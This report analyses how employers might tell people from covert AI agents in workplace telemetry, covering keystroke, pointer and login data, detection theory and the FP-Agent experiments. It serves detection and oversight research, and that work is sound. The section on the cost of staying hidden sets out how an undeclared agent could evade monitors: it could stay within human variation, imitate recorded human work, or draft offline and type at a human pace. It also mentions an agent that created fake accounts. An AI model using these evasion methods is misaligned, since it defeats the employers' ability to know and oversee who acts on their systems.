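# Telling people from AI agents in workplace activity data

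## What workplace records contain and who may be behind an account

Workplace telemetry is the timestamped record of key presses, pointer movements, logins, commands and messages that software collects automatically while an account is in use. Employers keep it to measure work, secure their systems and reconstruct incidents. Scientific American reported in 2026 that some employers now log where workers are, what they say on the phone and how many keys they press per minute. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* covers a survey in which 8% of workers at the smallest firms and a quarter of staff at large ones were tracked this way. Northeastern University's *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examined nine widely used monitoring platforms and found that all of them passed identifying details of workers to outside companies.

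For most of the history of this software, an employer could assume that a person sat behind each named account. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and taking actions in software. Agents can now do a good deal of ordinary computer work, and most agents in offices are there openly. A covert agent is one that is active in an organisation without anyone having declared it, using the account of a real or invented person. This is a realistic possibility, since an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing made fake accounts in 2026. Typing is a reasonable place to look for signs of one, since Amazon has already caught a human impostor partly through delayed keystrokes.

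### What one line of each record looks like

The most detailed records are input events on the device. Clarkson University collected a set of them from 101 people during everyday computer use. Each line has three values: a time in units of 100 nanoseconds, a 1 or 0 for press or release, and a code for the key. An analyst can use these to calculate hold time, which is how long a key stays pressed, and the inter-key gap, which is the time between pressing one key and pressing the next. In *Keystroke Dynamics*, a benchmark data set that accompanies a 2009 paper, Killourhy and Maxion give the example of a volunteer who typed a full stop and then a "t". The hold time of the full stop was 149.1 milliseconds and the gap to the "t" was 397.9 milliseconds. Pointer records are similar, with a screen position in place of the key code. An employer that keeps only keystrokes per minute cannot recover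 this detail later.

Remote desktops also produce records of network timing. Microsoft's Azure Virtual Desktop, which runs a worker's desktop on a distant server, writes a line every two minutes with the estimated bandwidth, the average round-trip time and an identifier that can be traced to the user's connection. A line with invented values would be `09:42, connection 7f3a, 8200 KB/s, 38 ms`. The round-trip time is a two-minute average, so it can't show the delay on a single keystroke. It also covers only the connection between the user's device and the server, so if somebody abroad is controlling that device over a second link, the delay on that link isn't included. Response latency, the time between an event that calls for a reaction and the account's next action, is a different measure. An analyst has to compute it from a pair of records, such as the arrival of a message and the reply.

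Login records are far sparser. An audit line from Microsoft's Office 365 contains an identifier, the user's email address, a description of the device, its network address and the operation, such as a login or a password reset. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) used 927,822 of these lines from 989 accounts over 180 days, or about five per account per day, which is as many input events as a reasonably quick typist makes in a second.

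Login records are also a poor guide to working hours. Researchers who study misconduct by insiders mostly use synthetic logs from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University because, as *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes, no comprehensive real data set is public. Each login entry in the CERT logs lists a user, a computer and a time. *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection* (2018) points out that "Logon" covers both logging in and unlocking the screen, but the data has no entry for locking it, so it doesn't show when a lunch break starts. Real logs can also include activity that happens without the user. Microsoft, for example, keeps a separate list of "non-interactive" sign-ins, in which an app or the operating system renews a user's access in the background. An entry at three in the morning may therefore come from a night worker, an agent,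 or a laptop left open.

According to Microsoft, administrators can filter its login logs by an "Is Agent" field, with the options yes and no. This helps with agents that have their own identity in the system. The field can't reflect an agent that works in a person's browser under that person's password, because that agent has no separate identity.

Commands and tool calls are another source. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can export a line for every tool it runs. According to Anthropic, the fields include the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how many milliseconds it took and where the permission came from. A line might contain `Bash, success=true, duration_ms=1840, source=config`, where Bash is the tool that runs typed commands. With detailed logging on, the line for a successful commit (a saved change to a body of code) includes the commit's identifier,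 so an analyst can match it to the repository. The repository's record of the commit has an author's name, a time and a short message, but anybody who controls the machine can set the author's name. Chat and email records contain the time, sender, recipients and text.

### How an agent's output becomes input events

A language model produces text. The harness, the software through which a model sees a screen and issues clicks, keystrokes and commands, turns that text into events. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents the cycle for the company's Claude models:

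1. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available actions.
2. The model replies with one or more structured requests. One reply might contain `left_click` at the coordinates [640, 60], then `type` with the text "pictures of cats", then `screenshot`.
3. The harness carries out the requests in order, stops at the first failure, and returns the results along with the new picture of the screen.
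4. The model replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no request for an action.

The `type` request contains sixteen characters and no timing information. The harness and the computer it runs on determine how long each key stays down. The click request gives a destination, and the harness's programmers decide whether the pointer glides or jumps there. The model affects timing mainly between replies, while the harness waits for the next one. Anthropic lists this delay as a limitation and warns that the model may be too slow compared with a person using a computer. A simple harness like this should therefore leave a log of quick bursts with pauses between them.

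*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven browsing agents on a website built for the purpose and found that they entered text in different ways. ChatGPT Agent pastes its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude for Chrome by default sets the content of a field directly, so the page receives a "change" event but no key presses. Browser Use, an open-source agent, sends one key at a time. Its code sets a pause of 18 milliseconds between keys and a hold time of 1 millisecond, but the web page measured an average pause of 5.31 milliseconds and an average hold time of 10.19. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the events and then processed them in bursts.

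Knowing the product is not enough to predict how an agent enters text either. The code of Skyvern, another open-source agent, inserts most of a long text directly and types only the last 20 characters, and Wang and colleagues measured this behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), however, recorded no key presses from Skyvern. It also found that ChatGPT's agent typed character by character, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it pasted text. Different versions or tasks could explain the disagreement.

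All of these events happen inside a web page, but an employer's monitoring software often runs elsewhere. Browser Use sends its keystrokes through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets one program control a browser, and they never pass through the operating system's keyboard input. A logger at that lower level would record no typing while a form fills up. An agent with command-line access can edit files without using the screen or clicking anything.

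### Four kinds of operator

A person, a fixed script, an AI agent, or a mixture of these may be behind an account. A fixed script follows steps its author set in advance. An everyday example is the mouse jiggler, a device or program that moves the pointer so that its owner appears busy. In a survey covered by ITPro, one worker in six admitted to using one. An agent chooses each action based on what it finds on the screen, so the order of its actions can vary as much as a person's, even where its keystrokes are mechanical. This is a good reason to treat scripts and agents separately, as *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) does, with separate classes for people, bots and agents.

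Those three classes leave out the hybrid operator, an account whose activity comes partly from a person and partly from an AI agent. For example, a programmer might type a request, let the agent edit files for twenty minutes, read the result and fix two lines by hand. Claude Code records active time separately for keyboard interaction (`user`) and for the agent's tools and replies (`cli`). Where agents are ordinary work tools, many honest workers' accounts will contain both kinds of activity. Labeling such an account "machine" is correct but not useful to the employer.

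Asking whether activity came from a human or a machine combines three questions: who typed, who decided and who authorised. The answers can easily differ. If a worker copies an agent's answer into a form by hand, the worker typed it but the agent decided the content. A worker who dictates an exact command to an agent has made the decision without typing. An agent that answers customers overnight does the typing and most of the deciding, on the authority of a manager who isn't supervising it at the time.

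Input events are evidence of who typed, but only weak evidence on other questions, such as who authorised an action. To establish authorisation, an employer needs other records, and these are incomplete. Red Canary, a security company, published the raw log of a suspicious email that an agent sent on a user's behalf. The log contains the agent's identifier and the time of the access token, the digital pass that let it act. The token's time is 15:21:45, about five minutes before the email's entry at 15:27:05. These fields establish that the agent had a token, but not that the user wanted the email or ever saw it.

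Claude Code's records also give the source of each permission. `user_temporary` means that a person chose "Yes" at a prompt, and `config` means that a rule or setting decided automatically. But in an interactive session, when a person chooses a "Yes" that covers the rest of the session, only that choice is logged as `user_temporary`, and every later action it allows is logged as `config`. Claude Code also logs the event for a submitted prompt when it starts a turn on its own. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to work out who made a request when a team shares one agent in a chat channel.

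### A known person or any person

Behavioural biometrics, the established field that works with typing and pointer records, was developed to verify users' identities, not to tell people from AI agents. IBM's *What is behavioral biometrics?* defines it as a form of authentication in which software builds a model of how one user types and moves the mouse, then compares later sessions with that model. IBM's own product needs at least eight sessions to build the model.

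In one of the classic experiments, Killourhy and Maxion had 51 people type the same password 400 times each. They trained detectors on one typist at a time and tested whether these could tell that typist from the other 50, so every impostor was human. The best of the 14 detectors had an average equal-error rate of 9.62%, which is the rate of both false alarms and misses when the threshold is set to make the two equal. An alarm from such a system means that the typing doesn't match the account owner's usual typing, and the cause could be a colleague, a sprained wrist, a new keyboard or an agent.

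Comparing each new session with an account's stored profile will miss a covert agent that has run an invented employee's account since the first day, because the profile is the agent's own. To catch that account, a detector has to recognise people in general, including those whose activity it has no examples of, so it needs examples from many people and many agents. Good results at matching sessions to stored profiles do not carry over to this task.

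### How to score a detector

Suppose that an employer runs a detector on 1,000 sessions, of which agents produced 20.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of agent sessions that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human sessions that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 18 of 67, or 27%, so nearly three of every four flagged sessions are human. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low; here it is 0.41. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the average, called macro-F1.

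On a test set of 500 agent sessions and 500 human ones, the same detector flags 450 of the agent sessions and 25 of the human ones. The two rates are the same as before, but precision is now 95% and F1 is 0.92. A published F1 therefore means little without the mix of sessions it was measured on, and laboratory mixes can be far from any office's. Wang and colleagues, for example, collected 7,000 agent sessions and 546 human ones.

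AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of agent and human sessions or on the choice of a threshold. Most detectors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random agent session scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one agent and one human session, and if the agent has the higher score in 18,816 of them, AUROC is 0.96. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no employer could use. For a workforce of thousands, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate matters most, and measuring it takes many human sessions. A detector that flags none of 100 independent human sessions could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

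For any signal in these records, we need to find out whether it can separate the kinds of operator at an error rate a workforce could accept, and for how long. Adaptation is any change on the automated side, deliberate or not, that alters the signals a detector relies on. Decay is a detector's loss of accuracy after training, whether through adaptation or through ordinary change in people and software.

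Training on workplace records might make an AI agent's choice of actions more like a person's. The harness would still set the rhythm of its keystrokes, which a developer can change by editing a number. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and clicks to train AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]". In June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the programme.

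## Theory: how much behaviour a detector needs, and where its limits lie

A detector's only evidence is the record, so statisticians treat detection as a test between two probability distributions, one for the records that people produce and one for the records that agents produce. Where the two overlap, every possible detector makes mistakes. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, or TV. It is half the sum, over all possible records, of the absolute difference between each record's probabilities under the two distributions. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record could come from both.

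Suppose that an employer records only how quickly an account answers a message, and that the true figures (invented here) are these:

| Reply time | People | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 5 to 60 seconds | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Over 60 seconds | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and TV is half that, or 0.2. An employer that flags every reply under five seconds catches 30% of the agents' replies and wrongly flags 10% of the people's. The gap between those rates is 20 points, the same as TV, and no other rule can produce a wider gap. In general, a detector's true-positive rate is at most its false-positive rate plus TV.

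Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. On a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, AUROC is the area under the detector's curve. That curve can't rise above a line that starts at a height of TV, climbs one for one and goes flat when it reaches 1. The area under the line gives the limit:

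AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about AI-generated text, but they note that the theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to keystrokes or logins. Only some pairs of distributions reach this limit. In the example above, ranking replies from fastest to slowest gives an AUROC of 0.64.

The limit is stricter at the low false-positive rates an employer would want. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of agents. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

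The total variation distance (TV) between people and agents in real telemetry is unknown, but experiments can give a lower bound. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) explains that if a classifier is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of both, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90% means a TV of at least 0.8 for the people and agents in that experiment. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence about TV, because the classifier itself may be poor.

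TV also depends on what the employer records. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes this point about text, arguing that the overlap is a property of the observation and that better software can't recover information the observation doesn't contain. TV is smaller if an employer keeps only keystrokes per minute than if it keeps every key press, and a longer record usually makes it larger.

### How evidence adds up

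A single key press is weak evidence of who made it. Suppose a measurement such as the gap between key presses is normally distributed with the same spread for people and agents, but the agents' mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher. If the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, the difference is 10 milliseconds. One observation gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Averaging *n* independent observations leaves the shift unchanged but divides the random variation by √*n*, so the two groups of averages are 0.1 × √*n* standard deviations apart. AUROC is then Φ(0.1 × √*n* / √2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean.

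| Independent observations | AUROC | Agents caught at 1% false positives | Agents caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1% | about 0% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 80% | 29% |
| 2,500 | above 0.999 | above 99% | 90% |

Halving the shift quadruples the observations needed. With a shift of 0.05, an AUROC of 0.76 takes 400 observations and 0.99 takes 4,000.

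Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. They accepted the limit for a single passage but noted that a platform judging an account usually has many of its posts. They showed that the number of independent samples needed grows as 1/TV², so detection is possible for any difference above zero if the record is long enough. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. A second passage could not improve an ideal detector that much, so the classifier was probably not using all the information in the single passages.

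The table is encouraging for detection with detailed records. A quick typist who produces five input events a second reaches 2,500 in a little over eight minutes, while an account that generates five login lines a day would need 500 days. The experiments on response latency and the order of actions address how accuracy grows with the number of events in practice.

Using several kinds of signal can shorten the time to detection. Ousat, Shariatnasab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Application Defense Against Evasive Web Scans through Behavioral Analysis*, applied the same theory to people and bots on websites and concluded that this time falls in proportion to the number of kinds of signal. They proved this by treating a narrow record, such as pointer movement alone, as a random selection of independent events from the full record. The gain therefore comes from having more events per second.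 It will be smaller where signals overlap, as they often do, since a click normally follows a pointer movement.

Hybrid operators are harder to detect because a person's actions are mixed with an agent's. If an agent produces a tenth of an account's actions, scattered at random among a person's, it shifts the account's average behaviour a tenth as much as it would if it produced them all. A detector then needs about 100 times as many observations, for example 100,000 instead of 1,000. An agent that works in unbroken stretches is easier to find because an analyst can test each stretch separately.

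The calculations for faint signals matter mainly when an agent differs only slightly from people, as it may once a developer has removed the obvious differences. Browser Use's hold time of about 10 milliseconds per key press is a large difference. If no person types like that, TV is close to 1 after a handful of key presses, and the calculations are irrelevant.

### When more data stops helping

The table assumes that observations are independent, but in real behaviour they aren't. Somebody copying figures from a document, for example, types slowly for a while, then speeds up. If each gap has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, then 1,000 gaps carry about as much evidence as 333 independent ones, and the detector needs a record three times as long. Chakraborty and colleagues reached a similar result for text. Their formula for correlated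 samples has an extra term that grows with the strength of the correlation and the number of samples in each related group. In workplace data, the natural groups would be tasks, sessions and days.

Lasting differences between individuals can prevent detection, whereas correlation that fades only delays it. People have their own habitual speeds, which is why Killourhy and Maxion's detectors could tell typists apart. Suppose that people's long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same size as the shift in the example, and that agents' averages vary as much. A longer record then gives a more exact estimate of an account's own average, but the employer still can't tell whether a slightly high average belongs to an agent or to an unusual person. AUROC never rises above 0.76, however long the employer watches. If the individual differences are three times as large, it never rises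 above 0.59.

Radio engineers call this problem an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. If the strength of the background noise is known exactly, a receiver can detect any signal, given enough samples. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that when the noise strength is uncertain, the receiver can't do this below a certain signal strength, even with unlimited samples. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which is about brain recordings, gives the critical ratio as ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ measures the uncertainty. If the noise could be stronger or weaker than assumed by a factor of 1.1, ρ is 1.1, and the receiver can't reliably detect a signal with less than about 19% of the noise's power. In workplace data, the noise is ordinary human variation, and employers know its size much less exactly than engineers know the noise in a radio.

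Garland used this uncertainty to derive a lower bound on the rate of false accusations. A university that checks an essay doesn't know how that particular student writes, so it has to allow for many human distributions instead of one. Suppose that for some share of students, the TV between the student's distribution and the AI model's is at most δ. The average false-positive rate is then at least that share multiplied by (true-positive rate − δ).

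In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a TV of 0.05 of the AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. These are spread unevenly, since each student in that 10% has at least a 75% chance of being falsely accused. If the university instead caps the false-positive rate at 1% for every student, and the nearest student is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

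Garland chose these numbers for illustration and nobody has measured them, but there is evidence that such groups exist. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human. Schnell contrasts this with a later study of graduate admission essays, in which detectors built for that one exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers.

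Text detectors and telemetry detectors measure different things, but the lesson about baselines should apply to both. An employer that tests a detector on its own staff and their tasks has a better chance of telling workers from agents than one that buys a detector tuned on other people. Even then, some workers may resemble agents for good reasons, likely including those who dictate, use assistive software or paste prepared answers. A longer record makes most workers easier to distinguish from agents, but not those whose lasting habits match an agent's.

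A personal baseline gets round the wall only if the account changes hands after the employer has recorded its owner's habits.

### What it costs to stay hidden

So far the agent's behaviour has been fixed, but an agent, or the person running it, might keep its deviations small enough to escape notice. The theory of covert communication addresses a similar problem. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, by radio while a warden, Willie, listens for any sign that she is transmitting.

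They proved that in *n* uses of the channel Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while Willie does hardly better than guessing. If the number of bits grows any faster than √*n*, then with a long enough record either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Willie needs only a simple meter of total power to hold Alice to this limit, which is called the square-root law.

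Alice's limit comes from the same square root. Over *n* moments, the total noise power that Willie measures varies by chance by an amount proportional to √*n*, and Alice's extra power has to stay within that variation. If she transmits for 100 times as long, she can send only ten times as much, so her rate per hour falls to a tenth.

Undeclared work on a shared server is a closer analogy to a covert agent. Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, considered a server that is supposed to handle only one customer's jobs but secretly handles others. The customer sees how many jobs the server completed in each busy period, which runs from when a job arrives at an idle server until the server is idle again. They showed that the number of extra jobs the server can hide is again proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the number of busy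 periods, and worked out the constant.

Suppose a customer's own jobs keep a server busy half the time, and the server's operator wants the customer's false-alarm rate and miss rate to add up to at least 0.9, where guessing gives 1. By their formula, the operator can hide about 49 extra jobs in 10,000 busy periods, during which the server handles about 20,000 jobs. In a million busy periods, the operator can hide about 490 among two million, so the hidden share falls from roughly 1 job in 400 to 1 in 4,000. Sahithi and colleagues found the same square-root growth when the customer sees only how long each busy period lasted.

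Large jobs are harder to hide. Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020), in *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*, studied an intruder who inserts jobs one at a time when the server falls idle. The square-root law held as long as the intruder's jobs took, on average, less than twice as long as the owner's. When they took four times as long, the number that could be hidden grew only as the fourth root of *n*, the number of busy periods, so 10,000 times as many busy periods allowed only ten times as many hidden jobs.

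These results depend on conditions that an office may not meet. In the radio version, Alice and Bob share a secret codebook, which matters little here because a covert agent can do its work without sending anyone a hidden message. The noise is also independent from one moment to the next, and Willie knows how strong it is and when to listen. Those conditions matter a great deal, and relaxing them mostly helps whoever is hiding:

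- **Unknown noise.** If Willie doesn't know the strength of the background noise, Alice can transmit at a steady rate indefinitely, according to work that *Wireless Covert Communications Aided by Distributed Cooperative Jamming over Slow Fading Channels* (2021) summarises. This is the SNR wall again. An employer that doesn't know how much its own staff vary is in Willie's position.
- **Unknown timing.** Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, note that Alice can send more if Willie doesn't know when she might transmit, because he has to search a much longer record.
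- **A copy of normal behaviour.** The same review describes hiding messages inside images and other files. A sender who has a statistical model of ordinary files can beat the square-root law, even if the model comes only from examples and improves as she collects more. For an agent, recordings of people at work could supply such examples.

The watcher can improve its position too. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives Willie all the side information he could physically obtain and lets him subtract everything he can explain before testing. The square-root law still holds, but the amount Alice can send covertly is proportional to the variance that remains. An employer could try something similar by accounting for each worker's task, meetings and software before looking for anomalies. But the result requires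 Willie to know how large the remaining variance is, so it doesn't remove the wall.

How much of the law carries over depends on how the agent is hiding. When Alice is silent, Willie hears only genuine noise. An agent that runs a whole account has no genuine activity to hide in, because it produces everything, including the part that is meant to look ordinary. If its imitation is slightly wrong in a fixed way, the evidence against it grows with every action. To stay hidden over *n* actions from an employer that knows what its human workers' activity normally looks like, the agent would have to make the error in each action shrink as 1/√*n*. It would also have to do this without knowing how long the employer will keep the logs or when somebody will reanalyse them.

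Staying hidden reduces an agent's output only if its useful work leaves detectable traces. Suppose an agent can risk 10 telltale bursts of fast work in 1,000 actions. Under the square-root law, it can risk about 100 in 100,000, so the bursts have to become ten times rarer. If its output depends on those bursts, the agent must do less per day to stay hidden for longer. But it could also think and draft outside the monitored system and enter the results at a human pace. Its hidden output could then be as large as a fast worker's, and the law would limit only how often its typing could differ detectably from a person's.

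### Ten agents among ten thousand accounts

Even a detector that does well on these measures can be hard to use, because covert agents are presumably rare. If agents run 10 of an employer's 10,000 accounts, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 9 of the agents and about 100 of the 9,990 people. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Daily monitoring makes this worse. If each person had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged each day, about 92% of people would be flagged at least once in 250 working days (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). The employer would have to handle about 100 false flags a day, or 25,000 a year.

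However, independent errors would also be easy to fix. A person would collect two or three flags a year and an agent about 225, so the employer could wait until an account had 20 flags and falsely accuse almost nobody. If the errors instead come from people's lasting habits, the detector flags the same 100 people every day, and counting flags can't separate them from the agents. Real errors probably lie between these extremes, so an employer needs to know how often false flags recur on the same people as well as how many there are.

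The usable false-positive rate depends on what the employer wants. These are the highest rates that would meet four possible aims, with the same 10,000 accounts and a true-positive rate of 90%:

| Aim | Highest false-positive rate per test |
|---|---|
| One test per account, half of flags right | 0.09% |
| One test per account, 90% of flags right | 0.01% |
| Daily tests for a year, at most 1% of people ever flagged | 0.004% |
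| Daily tests for a year, half of flagged accounts right | 0.0004% |

The last two rows assume that errors are independent and that the employer acts on a single flag. If only one of the 10,000 accounts were an agent, the rates needed for half or 90% of flags to be correct would be about ten times lower.

In the idealised model with a shift of 0.1, even the strictest of these rates requires only about 3,300 observations per test. That figure shouldn't be reassuring, because it assumes that the normal distribution is accurate for the most unusual few people in a million and that everyone has the same baseline.

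To confirm a false-flag rate below 0.01%, an employer would also need about 30,000 independent human sessions without one false flag. Even if a detector flagged none of the human sessions that Wang and colleagues collected, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. Thousands of sessions from a few dozen people wouldn't be enough either, because each person's sessions mostly repeat the same habits.

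A detector with a 1% false-positive rate could still be useful for a single screening if the next step is quick and harmless. A flag raises the chance that an account belongs to an agent from 0.1% to 8%, and short checks of the 109 flagged accounts would find 9 of the 10 agents. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, about 8 agents and 1 person would be flagged by both. A second detector that used the same keystrokes would probably misclassify the same people, so its mistakes wouldn't be independent.

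A better second test would gather new evidence. Schnell compares an AI-text detector, which has to work with a finished essay, to the questioner in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the last answer. The best adaptive strategy is always at least as informative as the best fixed list of questions, and can be much more informative. An employer can use this approach with a flagged account by asking its owner to explain a recent decision, then following up on anything that sounds odd.

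## Experiments on typing, pointing and scrolling

A few research groups have recorded people and AI agents doing the same tasks on the same web pages. Their typing and pointer movements differed so much that a detector could recognise most agents within minutes. It is much less clear how well these results apply to offices, because the people were mostly students or paid volunteers doing short tasks, and most of the agents ran with their ordinary settings.

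### Seven agents and 56 students

The largest of these experiments is FP-Agent, which Wang and colleagues ran at the University of California, Davis. Visitors to their website had three tasks: book a flight through a form with a date picker and drop-down menus, search a shop for keyboards under $50 and put three in the cart, and read a forum thread about AI chatbots and post a summary. The experiment tested seven agents: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use, Skyvern, Atlas (OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent), Comet (a similar browser from the search company Perplexity) and Meta's Manus, which runs in the cloud. Each agent did 1,000 runs, split evenly between the tasks.

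The human participants were 56 undergraduates who worked on their own computers for extra credit. Each did every task three times. That would make 504 sessions, but the data set contains 546.

The researchers described each session using 50 features of behaviour, such as the median hold time and the spread of scroll distances, and 418 features of the browser, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to classify each session as produced by one of the seven agents or by a person. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing.

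F1 was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone (roughly one mistake in 1,500 test sessions), and 1 with both.

The mistakes behind the 0.82 were between agents. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude ran on the same MacBook and had identical browser properties there, so the 0.82 doesn't measure how well those properties separate people from agents. No student's computer happened to match any agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that this might not hold outside the experiment. A covert agent on an employee's company laptop would certainly match the employee, because both would have the same screen, fonts and time zone.

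The researchers also tried the free tools for blocking AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. These stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, while FP-Agent recognised all seven. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents still finished the tasks. The comparison favours FP-Agent, because it was trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents and Cloudflare's paid products weren't tested.

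### Why the agents stood out

Several agents hardly typed at all. Atlas and Comet triggered a paste event from code, and on Windows Comet first pressed Ctrl+A to select the field's existing contents, holding the keys for an average of 3 milliseconds. Claude normally filled fields directly. When the forum prompt told the agents to type their reply instead of pasting it, only Claude switched to keystrokes.

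These are the average times for the agents that typed text and for the students. The pause runs from the release of one key to the press of the next, so adding it to the hold time gives a rough measure of typing speed.

| | Pause (ms) | Hold time (ms) | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 | 670 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 | 65 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 | 48 |
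| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 | 18 |
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 | 4.6 |

The students typed about 55 words per minute, and Manus, the slowest of the agents, typed four times as fast. The students' pauses also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, against less than 1 for every agent in the table. An employer wouldn't need machine learning to tell the two groups apart, because a rule that flagged any session with an average pause under 20 milliseconds would catch all four agents and probably none of the students.

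Hold time alone is less reliable. ChatGPT Agent held Ctrl and V for 67 milliseconds on average, which is quick but possible for a person. Manus's 53 milliseconds is also possible, but it hardly varied from key to key. Wang and colleagues also saw students press the next key before letting go of the last one. Their features didn't include this overlap, so a detector could probably get more information from the same recordings.

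The agents used the delete key about as often as the students did, so an employer that took corrections as a sign of a person would mistake both agents for people. Delete keys made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's, rates comparable to the students'. Manus seems to press delete to clear a field before filling it. Skyvern would type a phrase, delete it, and type another with the same meaning, perhaps because its model had produced several versions.

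Pointer movement was one of the clearest signals. When a person moves the pointer across a web page, the browser reports a stream of positions, and an analyst can calculate how the path curves and changes direction. The agents produced a single position, where they were about to click, and then a press and a release, so there was no path to measure. The range of angles in the pointer's path was the second most important feature in the combined classifier.

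Some agents may produce more pointer movement. *Whose Agent Are You?*, an experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, measured pointer paths of more than 150 pixels on a simple form for agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and attributed them to real movement between clicks. Total length can't confirm this, because a few long jumps can add up to the same distance as a smooth glide. The Anthropic agent in this experiment also worked from screenshots, through a different harness from the Chrome extension that Wang and colleagues tested.

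People usually scroll continuously with a wheel or trackpad, while all seven agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the part they needed in zero milliseconds and stopped at nearly the same positions in run after run, probably because they read the page's code and knew where each element was. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in shorter bursts, as an agent would if it had to look at a new screenshot each time. Browser Use did some of both. The students generally scrolled for longer than the agents and varied more, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and longer than they did, so a detector that relied on scroll distance alone would misclassify it.

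Most of these traces come from the harness. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* also attributes its signal to automation software rather than to the model's reasoning.

### What the near-perfect scores depend on

FP-Agent's training and test data came from the same agents doing the same tasks with the same prompts. To see how much the shared tasks mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone as input, F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight form. One reason is that the tasks call for different actions. The flight form has many short fields, while the forum reply is one long text, which Claude typed and Skyvern mostly inserted from code.

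Adding browser features brought the scores back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those features mostly reflect the laboratory's machines and the agents' cloud servers, so they wouldn't help an employer looking for an agent on its own laptops. It is also unclear how many of the new mistakes involved people, because the scores are for picking the right class out of eight, and confusing Comet with Atlas lowers them as much as mistaking a student for an agent.

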